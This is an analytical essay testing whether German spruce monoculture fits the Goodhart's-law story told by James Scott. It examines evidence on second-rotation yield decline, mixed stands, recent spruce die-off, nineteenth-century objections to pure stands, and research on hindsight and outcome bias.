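A sceptic about the spruce disaster can point to the state of the land before planting. Powers (1999) recounts in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests* that much of Europe faced a wood crisis by the eighteenth century. Forests had once covered four-fifths of France, but in 1789 they covered only 14 percent. Early in the nineteenth century, foresters in central Europe converted depleted land and many hardwood forests to spruce. The domestic wood supply then recovered, as Scott accepts.

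The planted trees also grew fast. Pretzsch (2005), in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, compares yield tables for the main commercial species and finds that by age fifty, pure stands of spruce and Douglas fir produce two to four times as much dry stem wood as the others. They are still ahead at a hundred, but by less. A paper for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reports that plantations worldwide typically yield two to four times as much timber as natural forest grows.

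A tree species that produces twice as much timber as the alternatives can lose 30 percent in the second generation and still produce 1.4 times as much. The Goodhart diagnosis therefore holds only if later harvests fell because of the planting and another choice would have produced more timber over the long run. If spruce declined but still outproduced every alternative, foresters who ranked trees by their first harvest overestimated spruce but chose correctly.

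### Where the 20 to 30 percent comes from

Plochmann's estimate of a 20 to 30 percent loss over two or three generations of pure spruce comes from a single 1968 passage. In the passage as Scott quotes it, Plochmann calls the drop "a well known and frequently observed fact" but names no study, region or number of stands.

His range covers very different rates of decline. If yields fell 20 percent over three generations, each crop after the first was about 10.6 percent smaller than the one before. If they fell 30 percent over two generations, the second crop was 30 percent smaller than the first.

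Few third crops can have reached felling age by 1968, when Plochmann wrote. On an eighty-year rotation, the third crop on land first planted in 1800 was then only eight years old. Some planting began earlier and some rotations were shorter, but foresters must have judged many third crops by the height of young trees rather than by timber sold.

Plochmann compared later spruce with first-generation spruce, not with the old forest, so his figure cannot show that the plantations grew less timber than the woods they replaced. He also wrote of "many" pure stands, not all, a qualification people tend to leave out when they retell the story.

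### Spruce sickness

Eilhard Wiedemann reported the problem before Plochmann did, after the Saxon finance ministry commissioned him in the 1920s to investigate it. His *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen* (1925) dealt with declining and stagnating growth of spruce at the middle and lower altitudes of the Saxon state forests. The ministry paid for a 190-page study of slow growth, so it evidently regarded slow growth as a failure by its own standards, as the Goodhart diagnosis supposes. The altitudes matter because spruce in central Europe is naturally suited to cool, wet sites, and much of the lower ground suits beech better.

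According to Powers, reports like these gave rise to a dogma that pure conifers degrade the soil. He concludes from research by Krauss and colleagues (1939) and by Holmsgaard and colleagues in Denmark (1961) that "spruce sickness" was a problem of poorly drained lowlands with heavy clay. The roots of the old hardwoods had left channels through the clay. Under spruce these channels gradually clogged, and water stood in the soil during the wet season. The spruce kept its roots close to the surface, where they dried out in a drought. On better-drained land, spruce sickness occurred, if at all, only where earlier use had already damaged the soil.

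Powers treats this as a simple case of planting a tree in the wrong place, but his explanation supports the Goodhart diagnosis more than he suggests. If he is right, the first spruces on the clay did well partly because the hardwoods had left the soil drained, and the next crop no longer had that advantage. The first harvest would therefore have overstated how much spruce could keep producing there. The soil-nutrient explanation follows the same pattern, with fertility instead of drainage.

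Powers also reports a 1975 review by Stone, who judged many of the European declines in growth more myth than reality. Where foresters had kept detailed records, growth was generally better in the second generation. Where growth did decline, Stone blamed soil differences that predated the plantations, farming between one tree crop and the next, or litter gathering, which people commonly practised for decades.

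If litter gathering was the cause, the villagers' use of the forest reduced the timber, and the state's wish to keep them out looks more reasonable. But people had also gathered litter in the old woods, and presumably under the first spruces. Gathering can explain why the second crop was worse than the first only if it became heavier or its effects built up over time.

In FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, Julian Evans, who has measured plantations in southern Africa since 1968, takes a similar view to Stone's. He writes that the German reports of the 1920s were the first serious evidence of falling yields, but that later investigations did not confirm a widespread problem. He also warns that foresters rarely keep records from one rotation to the next, and that researchers have mostly compared rotations where someone already suspected a problem. That bias would make declines look more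 common than they are. But with so few records, the later investigations are only weak evidence that most German stands kept up their yields.

### Second crops on other continents

Trees mature much sooner in warmer countries, so foresters there have already grown several crops of pure conifers. Their results help separate the effect of growing one species from the effect of how people treat the ground between crops.

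In South Australia, second crops of radiata pine in the 1960s grew about 30 percent less than the first, according to Evans. Researchers then tried leaving the branches and litter on the ground after felling instead of burning them. Powers reports that young second crops treated this way grew faster than the first crop had. Foresters also controlled weeds and planted better stock, and second and third crops now outgrow the first by a good margin. These crops are still pure pine, so planting a single species cannot by itself have caused the earlier decline.

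Evans's own research, in Swaziland, has followed pure stands of another pine over three rotations. On 38 plots with soils from granite and gneiss, the second crop held 294 cubic metres of wood per hectare at thirteen or fourteen years, and the third held 326. Nobody fertilized these plots, but workers left the branches scattered on the ground. Some of the third crop probably came from better seed, which could hide a small decline, but a severe drought also slowed that crop's growth. Evans first thought the second crop was doing worse than the first, but when he compared more than a hundred matched plots in 1978, he found few statistically significant declines.

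Chinese fir has done much worse. Evans cites estimates that the second crop is about 10 percent smaller than the first, and the third up to 40 percent smaller than the second. At the upper end, the third crop would be about 46 percent smaller than the first. Its growers often remove whole trees, including the foliage, bark and sometimes the roots, then burn what remains and cultivate the soil intensively. Evans thinks these practices contribute substantially to the decline.

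These comparisons make it plausible that clearing and raking the forest floor did more harm in Germany than planting a single species did, but they do not test this directly. Three rotations of Swazi pine take about fifty years, less than one rotation of spruce, and a slow change in a cold, acid soil might not show up in that time.

### A century of faster growth

In Germany, foresters have measured some experimental plots since about 1870. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, used 36 plots of pure spruce and 22 of pure beech. The stands were even-aged, fully stocked and at most moderately thinned. A 75-year-old spruce stand added about 10 percent more volume a year in 2000 than one of the same age in 1960, and a beech stand about 30 percent more. The spruce figure is less certain because the researchers fitted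 their spruce model only to stands up to 60 years old and extended it to 75.

The trend also holds over a longer period and a larger area. *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends* (Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues, 2023) analysed 642 plots across Europe. It estimates that, for stands of the same age, the yearly growth of woody biomass rose from 1915 to 2015 by 18 percent in spruce, 35 percent in Scots pine and 75 percent in beech.

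These results are hard to reconcile with a steady decline in the growth of German spruce as a whole, but they do not rule out a decline from one generation to the next. The studies estimate growth from a stand's age and the calendar year, so they treat a first crop and a second crop alike if both are sixty years old in 2000. Growing conditions also changed a great deal. In the twentieth century Germany warmed by about 1°C and the growing season lengthened. Carbon dioxide in the air rose by more than 30 percent, and the nitrogen that central European forests receive from the air rose from about 2.5 to more than 9 kilograms per hectare a year.

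Nitrogen complicates matters most because it is a plant nutrient, so nitrogen pollution could have replaced some of what spruce, felling and litter gathering had taken from the soil. Evans gives better planting stock and the end of litter raking as further reasons for faster growth in Europe, although Pretzsch and Biber's team rule out breeding as a cause on their own plots. *Growth and Assemblage Dynamics of Temperate Forest Tree Species Match Physiological Resilience* still describes the main causes of the trend as uncertain.

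Suppose a second generation of spruce lost 20 percent of its growth to exhausted soil, while better conditions raised growth by 18 percent. Growth would then be 0.8 × 1.18, or about 0.94, of its earlier level, and a forester would see a fall of only 6 percent. If instead the measured rise of 18 percent is what remained after such a loss, better conditions alone would have raised growth by about 47 percent.

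Beech is a weak guide to how much the changed conditions should have raised spruce growth, because nobody has good reason to think that the two species respond equally to warmth and nitrogen. A defender of the Goodhart diagnosis might still make the comparison. Spruce growth rose to 1.18 times its earlier level and beech growth to 1.75 times, so spruce growth finished about a third below where it would have been if it had kept pace with beech, which is close to Plochmann's estimate.

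A treasury that sells timber benefits from extra growth whatever its cause. But the founders of scientific forestry don't deserve credit for the extra growth, because it came from farm and traffic nitrogen that they did not plan for.

### Would a mixed forest have grown more?

The founders disagreed about mixed stands. Pretzsch quotes Hartig's 1804 advice to convert every mixture of conifers and broadleaved trees into pure stands as soon as possible. Hartig feared that mixtures produced less. Cotta replied in 1828 that the preference for pure stands was an old and harmful prejudice. He expected mixtures to grow better and suffer less from insects and storms.

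Hartig was right about growth on many sites. Pretzsch compares total stem production at age 100 in nine experimental areas where foresters have grown spruce and beech both separately and together, with beech making up 30 to 50 percent of the mixture. The mixture produced about 70 percent as much as pure spruce on the sites that suited spruce best, and up to 130 percent as much on the sites that suited beech best.

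The mixture's growth always fell between that of the two pure stands, so wherever it outgrew pure spruce, pure beech grew even more. Measuring by dry weight also favours beech, which has denser wood. Hartig's rule was about volume, and a tonne of beech takes up only about 68 percent of the volume of a tonne of spruce.

These trials narrow the range of sites where choosing by the first harvest could have misled a forester. On the best spruce sites, pure spruce would have to decline by about 30 percent, the top of Plochmann's range, to match the mixture. On the best beech sites, the mixture outperformed pure spruce from the start. A forester who planted spruce there made the mistake of not comparing it with beech, whether or not the spruce later declined.

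The first harvest would have misled him only on the sites in between, where spruce at first outproduced the mixture by less than its yield later fell. If spruce yields fall by 20 percent, these are the sites where the mixture produces between 80 and 100 percent as much as first-generation spruce. The invented example is within this range, since the planted mixed forest produces 120 units, about 86 percent of the spruce's 140. This reasoning treats the experimental spruce as a first crop and assumes that the mixture's yield does not decline.

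Some other mixtures do better. In the Austrian Alps, larch and spruce together outgrew pure spruce by 22 to 28 percent and pure larch by 2 to 13 percent. Larch needs plenty of light and spruce tolerates shade, so they can share a site with less competition. A treasury that wanted the most timber might therefore have done well to plant mixtures in some places, but it would have had to choose the species carefully, because mixing species does not always increase the harvest.

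### The meaning of *Waldsterben*

Scott writes that a new term, *Waldsterben* or forest death, entered the German language to describe the worst cases of the decline. But the word belongs mainly to a different debate, about the fear of many Germans in the early 1980s that air pollution was about to kill their forests, whatever species grew in them. Kandler (1994) reviewed that debate in *Vierzehn Jahre Waldschadensdiskussion* and concluded that the predictions had not come true. Yearly surveys found that the condition of the crowns of all four main tree species improved and worsened at different times and in different regions, but there was no general fall in growth.

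Plochmann gave his estimate more than a decade before this debate, so *Waldsterben* cannot support it. Also, if repeated crops of spruce had exhausted the soil, the damage should have been concentrated in later generations of spruce, but the alarm extended to beech and oak.

Pollution badly damaged some forests. The 2014 study by Pretzsch and colleagues describes acid rain damage as largely confined to mountain tops, including those of the Ore Mountains in Saxony. Anyone who examines poor spruce there today has to separate the effects of pollution from any effects of repeated planting. Scott would need evidence that spruce monoculture made the damage worse before he could use the word "Waldsterben" (forest death) to support his case, and he gives none.

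### The spruce losses since 2018

The recent losses are much less open to doubt. Klinck (2023), in *WZE-Ergebnisse für alle Baumarten*, reports that older spruce in Saxony-Anhalt's official survey of sample trees was missing an estimated 98 percent of its foliage on average, so nearly all of it was dead or dying. The averages were 40 percent for beech, 38 percent for oak and 19 percent for pine. Waldwissen's *Risiken und Chancen der Fichte in den Mittelgebirgen Thüringens und Sachsens* reports that low-lying spruce forests in Saxony and Thuringia are disappearing over whole areas, and rules out replanting spruce there as the climate worsens.

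The recent spruce deaths do not conclusively prove Scott's parable, because most of the foresters responsible lived in the twentieth century. An eighty-year-old spruce that died in 2018 began to grow in 1938. By then Wiedemann had reported poor growth at the lower altitudes of Saxony, where spruce has since died on a large scale. The founders of scientific forestry had no such evidence and could not have foreseen the warming that made the recent droughts worse. In any case, an owner who discounted at 3 percent would have given almost no weight to losses two centuries away.

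The vulnerability of the planted stands may support the Goodhart diagnosis, but the drought itself does not, since planting spruce did not cause it. A stand's growth while healthy is a poor measure of lasting yield if the fastest-growing stands are also the most likely to die early. Suppose pure spruce yields 140 units if it survives to felling and 70 if drought or beetles kill it, while a planted mixed forest always yields 120. Spruce then yields less on average if more than about 29 percent of its stands die early, even if the soil never declines.

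There is some evidence for this kind of vulnerability. In an experimental area at Schongau in Bavaria, the drought of 1976 sharply reduced the growth of spruce but not of beech. Pretzsch explains that beech can make up some of the loss in a mixed stand, because it grows faster when its neighbours weaken. Pests that specialize in spruce also find more food where every tree is spruce.

Growth studies tend to miss these losses because researchers usually abandon a plot after a storm or a beetle outbreak. Pretzsch and Biber's team excluded plots with such damage, so their figures describe how fast spruce grows where it survives. A nineteenth-century forester would have learned the same thing by measuring his best stands.

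But the recent tree deaths do not show how much of the damage came from planting spruce in pure stands. Spruces scattered among beech might have died in the same drought, in which case the mistake was planting spruce on dry lowland sites at all. Beech and oak suffered too. Only losses beyond those of a mixed forest on the same land would count as a Goodhart failure. Knocke (2025), in *Hope for the best expect the worst*, simulates future storms and droughts and describes the 40 percent of forest that is still monoculture as critical. That is a good reason to change these forests now, but a simulation of the future cannot be used to establish why earlier foresters went wrong.

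### How to find the cause

Plochmann's statement and Wiedemann's commission are good evidence that some later crops disappointed people who knew the woods well. But neither lets us separate the effects of spruce from those of litter gathering or bad drainage, because all three could occur in the same stand.

Researchers can compare two successive crops on the same plot, but the climate and the air change between them. If they instead compare a first crop with a second crop growing beside it, both have the same weather, but the two plots may have differed before anyone planted spruce on them, as Stone objected. Researchers can reduce both problems by following several such pairs over a long period and checking whether each first crop's advantage disappears when foresters replant its plot.

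Experiments that change one practice at a time, as the Australian ones did, give the best evidence about cause. In an equivalent experiment for spruce, foresters would take former mixed woodland on similar soil, plant some of it with pure spruce and some with a mixture, and rake the litter from half of each. Two full rotations would take 160 years. If growth fell only where they raked, raking would be the cause. If unraked pure spruce declined but the mixture did not, the cause would be the choice of species.

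Without such an experiment, we can make a credible case that planting spruce lowered later yields on some lowland clay soils, but we have no good basis for applying Plochmann's figure of 20 to 30 percent to German spruce in general. Goodhart's law fits best where foresters replanted spruce on those soils because the first crop had grown so well.

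## Whether the harmed values were unstated at the time

Cotta attacked the preference for pure stands in 1828, when a spruce planted in 1800 still had about fifty years to grow. At least one objection to the planted forest was therefore in print long before the first rotation ended. Calling a value "unstated" means that the objective leaves it out, but readers may take the word to mean that nobody had mentioned the value at all.

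An objective can leave out a value for four different reasons:

- *Taken for granted*: the principal holds the value but sees no need to mention it. A treasury that orders the largest constant harvest does not add that the soil must stay fertile.
- *Overruled*: other people state the value, and the principal decides against them.
- *Claimed as already served*: the principal accepts the value but believes, or says, that the existing objective takes care of it.
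- *Not yet conceived*: nobody at the time has the idea.

Each reason needs its own kind of evidence. Saxony's ministry paid for a long study of failing spruce in the 1920s, so it had presumably wanted lasting growth all along. Protests and debates can show that officials overruled a value. Showing that nobody had thought of a value is much harder, because silence in the official files may only mean that officials never asked the people who cared. A value can also move from one category to another as people learn more.

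### Firewood and grazing

The villagers' uses of the forest are the clearest case of a value that was stated at the time. The delegates in Vienna argued about them in 1849, after they had already caused a newspaper controversy in Prussia. In the autumn of 1842 Karl Marx, a young journalist in Cologne, wrote a series of articles for the *Rheinische Zeitung* about a bill on wood theft. The assembly of Prussia's Rhine Province had debated whether the law should treat gathering fallen wood as theft. Marx argued that felling a growing tree takes the owner's property, but picking up a dead branch takes something the tree has already shed. He defended gathering as a customary right of the poor and accused the assembly of making the state serve the forest owners.

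Lawmakers who had this argument in front of them cannot have overlooked the firewood. But the articles are about who may take wood, not which trees to plant. A ban on gathering would have hurt poor households in an old mixed wood too, so part of their loss came from property law rather than from the planting of spruce.

Historians of forestry may have made these objections seem rarer than they were. The forestry profession's own histories focused on its leading thinkers and institutions. According to Hölzl and Oosthoek, forest history moved closer to the study of social conflict only after historians of science turned to social questions in the 1970s. A reader of only the older books could easily have concluded that nobody had defended grazing.

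### Warnings from within the profession

Foresters also noticed the loss of the broadleaved woods while it was happening. In 1844 Carl Heinrich Edmund von Berg, a forestry inspector at Lauterberg in the Harz mountains, published a book on how spruce and pine were displacing the broadleaved forests of northern Germany. He set out to examine the change from the standpoint of forestry and the national economy. The next year he became director of the Saxon forestry academy at Tharandt, which Cotta had once headed, so the subject had attention inside the profession as well as outside it.

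In 1833 Cotta wrote a long report for a prince whose woods yielded little. He recommended mixed stands, mainly of conifers, because in foresters' experience they gave the highest yield if properly laid out and managed. The prince's foresters then began systematically converting the woods to conifers, mostly spruce with some pine and larch. Very often they ended up with pure spruce, which could happen without anyone openly rejecting Cotta's advice.

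Karl Gayer, a former district forester who taught at the University of Munich, made the fullest case for mixed forest in the 1880s. According to Windisch's *Mischwald und Klimaänderung*, Gayer's 1880 textbook argued that mixed stands improve the productivity of the site and supply excellent wood, so they are also more profitable than pure ones. Gayer regarded humus as the real treasure of the forest. In 1891 he made care for the powers of the site his first principle, and expected variety to follow from it.

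Gayer's *Der gemischte Wald, seine Begründung und Pflege, insbesondere durch Horst- und Gruppenwirtschaft* (1886) added an argument about markets. Railways and other new transport had at first brought German forests more customers. Then the same transport brought in foreign timber, substitutes replaced wood, and the whole world economy became depressed and uncertain. Gayer concluded that forestry was going through a momentous transition. Since foresters could not know what buyers would want in eighty years, he recommended a forest that could supply whatever buyers wanted in each period.

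Suppose demand for softwood will be either strong or weak when the trees are ready to cut. Pure spruce would earn 140 if demand is strong and 80 if it is weak, and a mixed forest would earn 120 or 100 (these figures are invented). Spruce earns more on average only if the chance of strong demand is above one half. A forester who ranks trees by today's price does not consider that chance.

Gayer criticized the state's means without questioning its aim. He promised fertile soil, good timber and steady sales, which were all reasons a treasury could accept. Officials in Hartig's time could take soil fertility for granted, but after Gayer published his warning in 1886, a Bavarian official who ordered pure spruce on unsuitable land was going against the advice of a leading professor.

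In the trials that Pretzsch compared, pure spruce outproduced mixtures with beech on the best spruce sites. A forester who disregarded Gayer on such a site may still have made a good decision about timber, but one who did so on wet lowland clay probably did not.

### A rationalist against monoculture

The Swedish botanist Henrik Hesselman (1874–1943) attacked monoculture as irrational, whereas Scott connects it with a belief in rational planning. Hesselman spent his career at the state's Institute of Experimental Forestry and eventually became its director. He wanted Sweden's forests to yield as much as possible, and he helped set up a national inventory of their timber.

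In 1905 he proposed a "fully rational" treatment of Sweden's wood meadows, open woods rich in species. Foresters would grow mixtures of ash, oak, elm and other trees suited to the light and soil, and the country would import less hardwood. After travelling through central Europe in 1921, he contrasted two schools of forestry. The mathematical school, he wrote, cared only for figures and produced lifeless stands of trees lined up like soldiers, while the biological school started from the soil. He called the pure conifer stands on old beech land in southern Sweden "abominations", because conifers alone did not improve the humus as beech leaves did.

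Hesselman supported intensive forestry. He recommended clearcutting in northern Sweden because he believed that sunlight would stimulate soil bacteria there to release nitrogen. He also belonged to a forestry society that campaigned against forest grazing. In a 1918 article, he made clear that he valued the vanishing heather moors, writing fondly of them and asking for a piece of them to become a national park. In the same article, he welcomed the planting of trees on the rest as good for the national economy.

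This account of his views is based on eleven of his texts from 1904 to 1937, interpreted in light of the debates and people around him. The texts include research papers and popular pamphlets that he wrote to persuade foresters and landowners. They are good evidence that a leading advocate of high yields could oppose monoculture on principle, but they don't show how many foresters agreed or what anyone planted. What a Swede wrote in 1922 also isn't evidence of what Prussian officials thought in 1800.

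Sweden later planted monocultures on a large scale anyway. After the Second World War, foresters had machines and artificial fertilizer, so they no longer depended on beech or birch leaves to feed the soil. They may still have cared about fertility but now had another way to supply it.

### Counting words in forestry journals

One scientist may be an exception, so evidence about the profession helps. Mårald, Langston and colleagues (2016), in *Changing ideas in forestry*, expected early foresters to have cared more about production and less about ecology than their successors. They also expected early American foresters to have paid less attention to local conditions than Swedish ones. To test both expectations, they collected ten years of articles, editorials and reviews from a leading forestry journal in each country, starting in 1902 for the United States and 1903 for Sweden. They compared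 these with texts from the American journal and a Scandinavian research journal from 2002 to 2011. The four collections contain about 9.6 million words.

A program counted how often certain terms occurred per 10,000 words. The researchers used these counts to choose search terms, then read the passages containing them, so that their own ideas about what mattered would have less influence on the selection.

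The early foresters wrote a great deal about timber. In the American journal, the word occurred 29.6 times per 10,000 words in 1912 and 4.9 times in 2011. But "production" and "profit" were no more common in the early American volumes than in the recent ones, and in the Nordic journals they became much more common over time. The word "ecology" was rare at first, but related concerns were common. American foresters wrote about water and watersheds as often in the 1900s as a century later, and in 1902 one urged his colleagues to see the forest "as an organic whole". American foresters also paid as much attention to local conditions as the Swedes did.

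In 1910, Hodson wrote of the Caribou National Forest that the real object was to grow the maximum amount of timber and to protect the headwaters of the streams completely, for irrigation and power. His stated objective therefore included water, as a constraint on timber growing.

Word counts are a limited guide to what people valued. Writers in the early Swedish journal discussed water at length, largely because they wanted to drain wet forests to grow more timber. A word count does not distinguish a plan to drain a bog from a plea to save one. Mårald and colleagues also point out that the recent Scandinavian journal is more academic than the early Swedish one, that the scanning software broke up some words, and that the searches of the early Swedish texts used Swedish terms.

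Their samples also leave out the decades after the Second World War, when practice changed most. The yearly harvest in American national forests rose from less than 5 million cubic metres in 1940 to nearly 27 million in 1987, despite what the profession's founders had written about organic wholes.

### Benefits in the wake of timber

German foresters later developed a doctrine explaining why they did not need separate instructions for the forest's other benefits. The forester Rupf put forward this *Kielwassertheorie*, or wake theory, around 1960. According to the theory, most of these benefits follow normal timber production as a wake follows a ship. *Zehntausend Klafter Holz oder grüne Menschenfreude?*, an essay on forestry and the common good, reports that specialists now regard the theory as outdated.

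Foresters had long treated timber production as a public service. In the dispute over soil rent, supporters of forest rent saw the common good largely as a supply of wood for people of every class, including future generations. A draft national forest law of 1920 put the common good first, but its drafters mainly wanted German forests to produce more raw material.

By 1950 the law in North Rhine-Westphalia described forests as important for landscape, climate, soil fertility and public health, far beyond their economic value to the owner. Dieterich's *Forstwirtschaftspolitik* (1953) set out a theory of forest policy, and his term "forest functions" became central to later law and planning. Critics of the term objected that forests do not perform functions, and that people expect different things from them. The critics had a point, because "function" suggests a service that the forest already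 provides, whereas an expectation may go unmet.

German law had already stated some of these values when Rupf put forward his theory. The theory made the empirical claim that producing timber also produces the other benefits, and did not deny these values. That claim can hold for some benefits and not others. It fails for grazing in the three-forest example, where local use falls as the first timber harvest rises.

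It does better for recreation. Germans make about 1.5 billion visits to forests a year, many of them presumably to planted conifers. Surveys of what visitors would pay put the value of local recreation at about 5 billion marks a year, compared with a net value added in forestry of about 2 billion marks in 1999. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that recreation could matter as much to the public as forestry production.

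The theory's success also depends on what the plantation is compared with. A spruce plantation protects soil and water better than bare ground does, but an old mixed wood might protect them better still. Borchers (2010), in *Segregation versus Multifunktionalität in der Forstwirtschaft*, calls even conifer plantations oases for ecology and recreation compared with intensively farmed fields. Borchers manages a private forestry business, so he has an interest in the matter. He complains that some people now reverse the theory and expect timber profits to follow in the wake of nature conservation.

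He also defends some of the planters. He writes that many of today's uniform conifer stands date from times of hardship, such as the years after the war, when foresters could hardly have established productive forests with other trees. He grants that Gayer and others had warned against one-sided forestry long before. On his account, the planters knew about the drawbacks but accepted them because of the emergency.

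### What an objection in print can prove

One can still argue that the harmed values were unstated, on the grounds that only the objective foresters followed counts. A value may appear in textbooks for a century without affecting any planting plan. Cotta's report of 1833 supports this argument, and so does Sweden's turn to monoculture after Hesselman. In West Germany, conservation associations first gained a direct part in this kind of forest planning in Hesse in the 1980s.

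The reply is right about the objective, but the value was still rejected rather than overlooked. It is harder to establish whether officials heard the objections. They almost certainly heard Gayer's, since he taught future foresters in Munich and became rector of the university in 1890. His argument slowly reached official policy. The Bavarian government's 1914 reply on soil rent called for more mixed stands, and Windisch writes that Bavaria's present forest law rests largely on Gayer's ideas.

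A second reply concerns biological diversity, a concept much younger than these debates. Gayer and Hesselman wanted several species of tree because mixtures would keep the soil fertile or supply more kinds of wood. Neither argument gives a forester a reason to protect a rare beetle that does not benefit the timber. Calling Gayer and Hesselman early defenders of biodiversity would attribute to them a value they did not express in these arguments.

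Some of their contemporaries valued wild nature for its own sake, or at least for science and the nation. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, which Hesselman led for a time, was founded in 1909. But its members mostly wanted reserves on land that people had hardly touched. They already had the idea of protecting nature but had not applied it to production forests.

The table sorts the main losses by the best evidence for each.

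| What suffered or was at risk | Dated evidence | Why the objective left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Grazing, litter and firewood | Marx's articles, 1842; Vienna congress, 1849 | Overruled |
| Soil fertility | Cotta, 1828; Gayer, 1880s | Taken for granted at first, later overruled in places |
| A choice of timber for future markets | Gayer, 1886 | Overruled, or lost in practice |
| Landscape, local climate and public health | State law, 1950; Rupf, about 1960 | Claimed as already served |
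| Species with no known use | Early reserves, from about 1909 | Overlooked in production forests; named as biological diversity only later |

The row for landscape and climate is the least certain for the founding period. German writers were discussing the effects of forests on temperature, rainfall and health by the 1860s, but we cannot infer from a doctrine from 1960 why a Prussian official ignored those effects in 1800. He may have assumed that any forest would provide them.

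Carbon storage is a clearer example of a value that nobody had conceived. No official in 1800 could have ordered his foresters to limit global warming by keeping carbon dioxide out of the air. Timber production can also serve this value, since long-lived wood products hold carbon and wood can replace coal or oil. Of the harms Scott emphasizes, only the loss of obscure species comes close to this case. People at the time knew about the lost pasture and firewood, and foresters were arguing about the soil before most of the nineteenth century's spruce was old enough to fell.

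## How knowing the outcome changes what seems to have been left out

Hartig's rule called for the greatest possible constant volume of wood. It did not mention soil, cattle, mushrooms, midges, wolves or the colour of the hills in October. Any written order leaves out countless things. Critics of the planted forest call only a few of the things this rule left out unstated values, usually those that were harmed and that people later came to care about.

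A critic who decides what an objective left out only after seeing the outcome can find an omission to fit any bad result, so the diagnosis does not explain any particular one. If the second harvest is poor, the critic can say that the objective left out the soil. If a gale flattens the trees, the critic can say that it left out stability, and if the price of softwood falls, that it left out a choice of timber. Had the state kept its mixed woods and run short of fuel, a critic could have said that it forgot the households who needed cheap firewood.

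Suppose an objective omits 1,000 things, and planting harms 300 of them, benefits another 300 and leaves the rest unaffected. Later generations come to prize ten of the 1,000, for reasons unrelated to what planting did to them. On average, planting will have harmed three of the ten and benefited another three, and the chance that it harmed at least one is about 97 percent. A critic is therefore almost certain to find an unstated value that the foresters harmed, even though in this example they harmed things at random. The prized things that benefited rarely appear in accounts of the case. Places to walk may be a real example of such a benefit, since many Germans now visit planted conifer woods.

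The villagers did lose pasture, regardless of how a critic came to notice it. But if a critic could have found a loss like this under almost any objective, finding one is weak evidence that the state chose its objective badly.

### Outcomes that look likely afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the first direct experiments on it. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

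Other groups of students judged other events, including a near-riot and two psychotherapy cases, which brought the total to 24 comparisons. In all 24, students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, the estimated chance of a British victory rose from 33.8 to 57.2 percent.

The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this fact 4.28 when they did not know the result, 5.78 when they believed the British had won and 4.11 when they believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, someone who knows that later spruce crops grew badly may treat as important a remark about humus that a forester in 1830 would have passed over.

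Trying to set the outcome aside helped very little. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, their estimates of its likelihood were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know the result, their estimates were 8.7 points too high. A historian who wants to know what a Prussian official could have expected in 1800 has much the same task.

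Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A 2024 study by Pinto found no significant effect, and Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, also failed to replicate the original and concluded that it is hard to replicate. Other researchers have found the bias among surgeons, nurses and voters, so it probably exists. But the conflicting replications give historians a good reason not to correct their own judgements by 10.8 points.

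### Decisions that look careless afterwards

People also think less of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the average difference was 0.70.

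This result has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The success and failure groups differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students read about someone who drew a card for money from an unfamiliar deck and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because the first card is a clue to what the unfamiliar deck contains. Yet after losses the students became less willing to let this person choose for them, and after wins they became more willing. Critics might be similarly unfair to a treasury that gave up spruce after one bad crop, if they remembered the crop and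 forgot that the treasury had learned from it.

The experiment closest to the forestry case concerns a precaution against a rare disaster. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 students listen to half an hour of recorded testimony about a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and so prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Some students decided whether to hire the operator at a planning hearing before any flood. The others acted as jurors after a flood and were told to consider only what the city had known when it decided.

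At the hearing, 24 percent chose to hire the operator, while 57 percent of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. About half the jurors were also warned about hindsight and asked to imagine how events could have turned out differently, but they were almost as likely as the other jurors to blame the city.

Part of the gap may arise because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. Students who reached the same verdict gave similar probabilities whether they were judging before or after the flood, so some may have settled on a verdict first and picked a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, so the jurors' estimates may have been more accurate, although the city could not have used them.

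These findings are most relevant to the charge that foresters should have known what pure spruce stands would do. A reader who has seen photographs of dead spruce on the hills of Saxony will probably judge the planters more careless than they would have from the documents alone.

### From probability and blame to values

The experiments provide much less evidence about judgements of value. Kamin and Rachlinski told their students what the operator and a flood would cost in dollars, so the students only had to estimate the probability of a flood. Fischhoff's students rated how much a fact contributed to the result, not whether anything was worth protecting.

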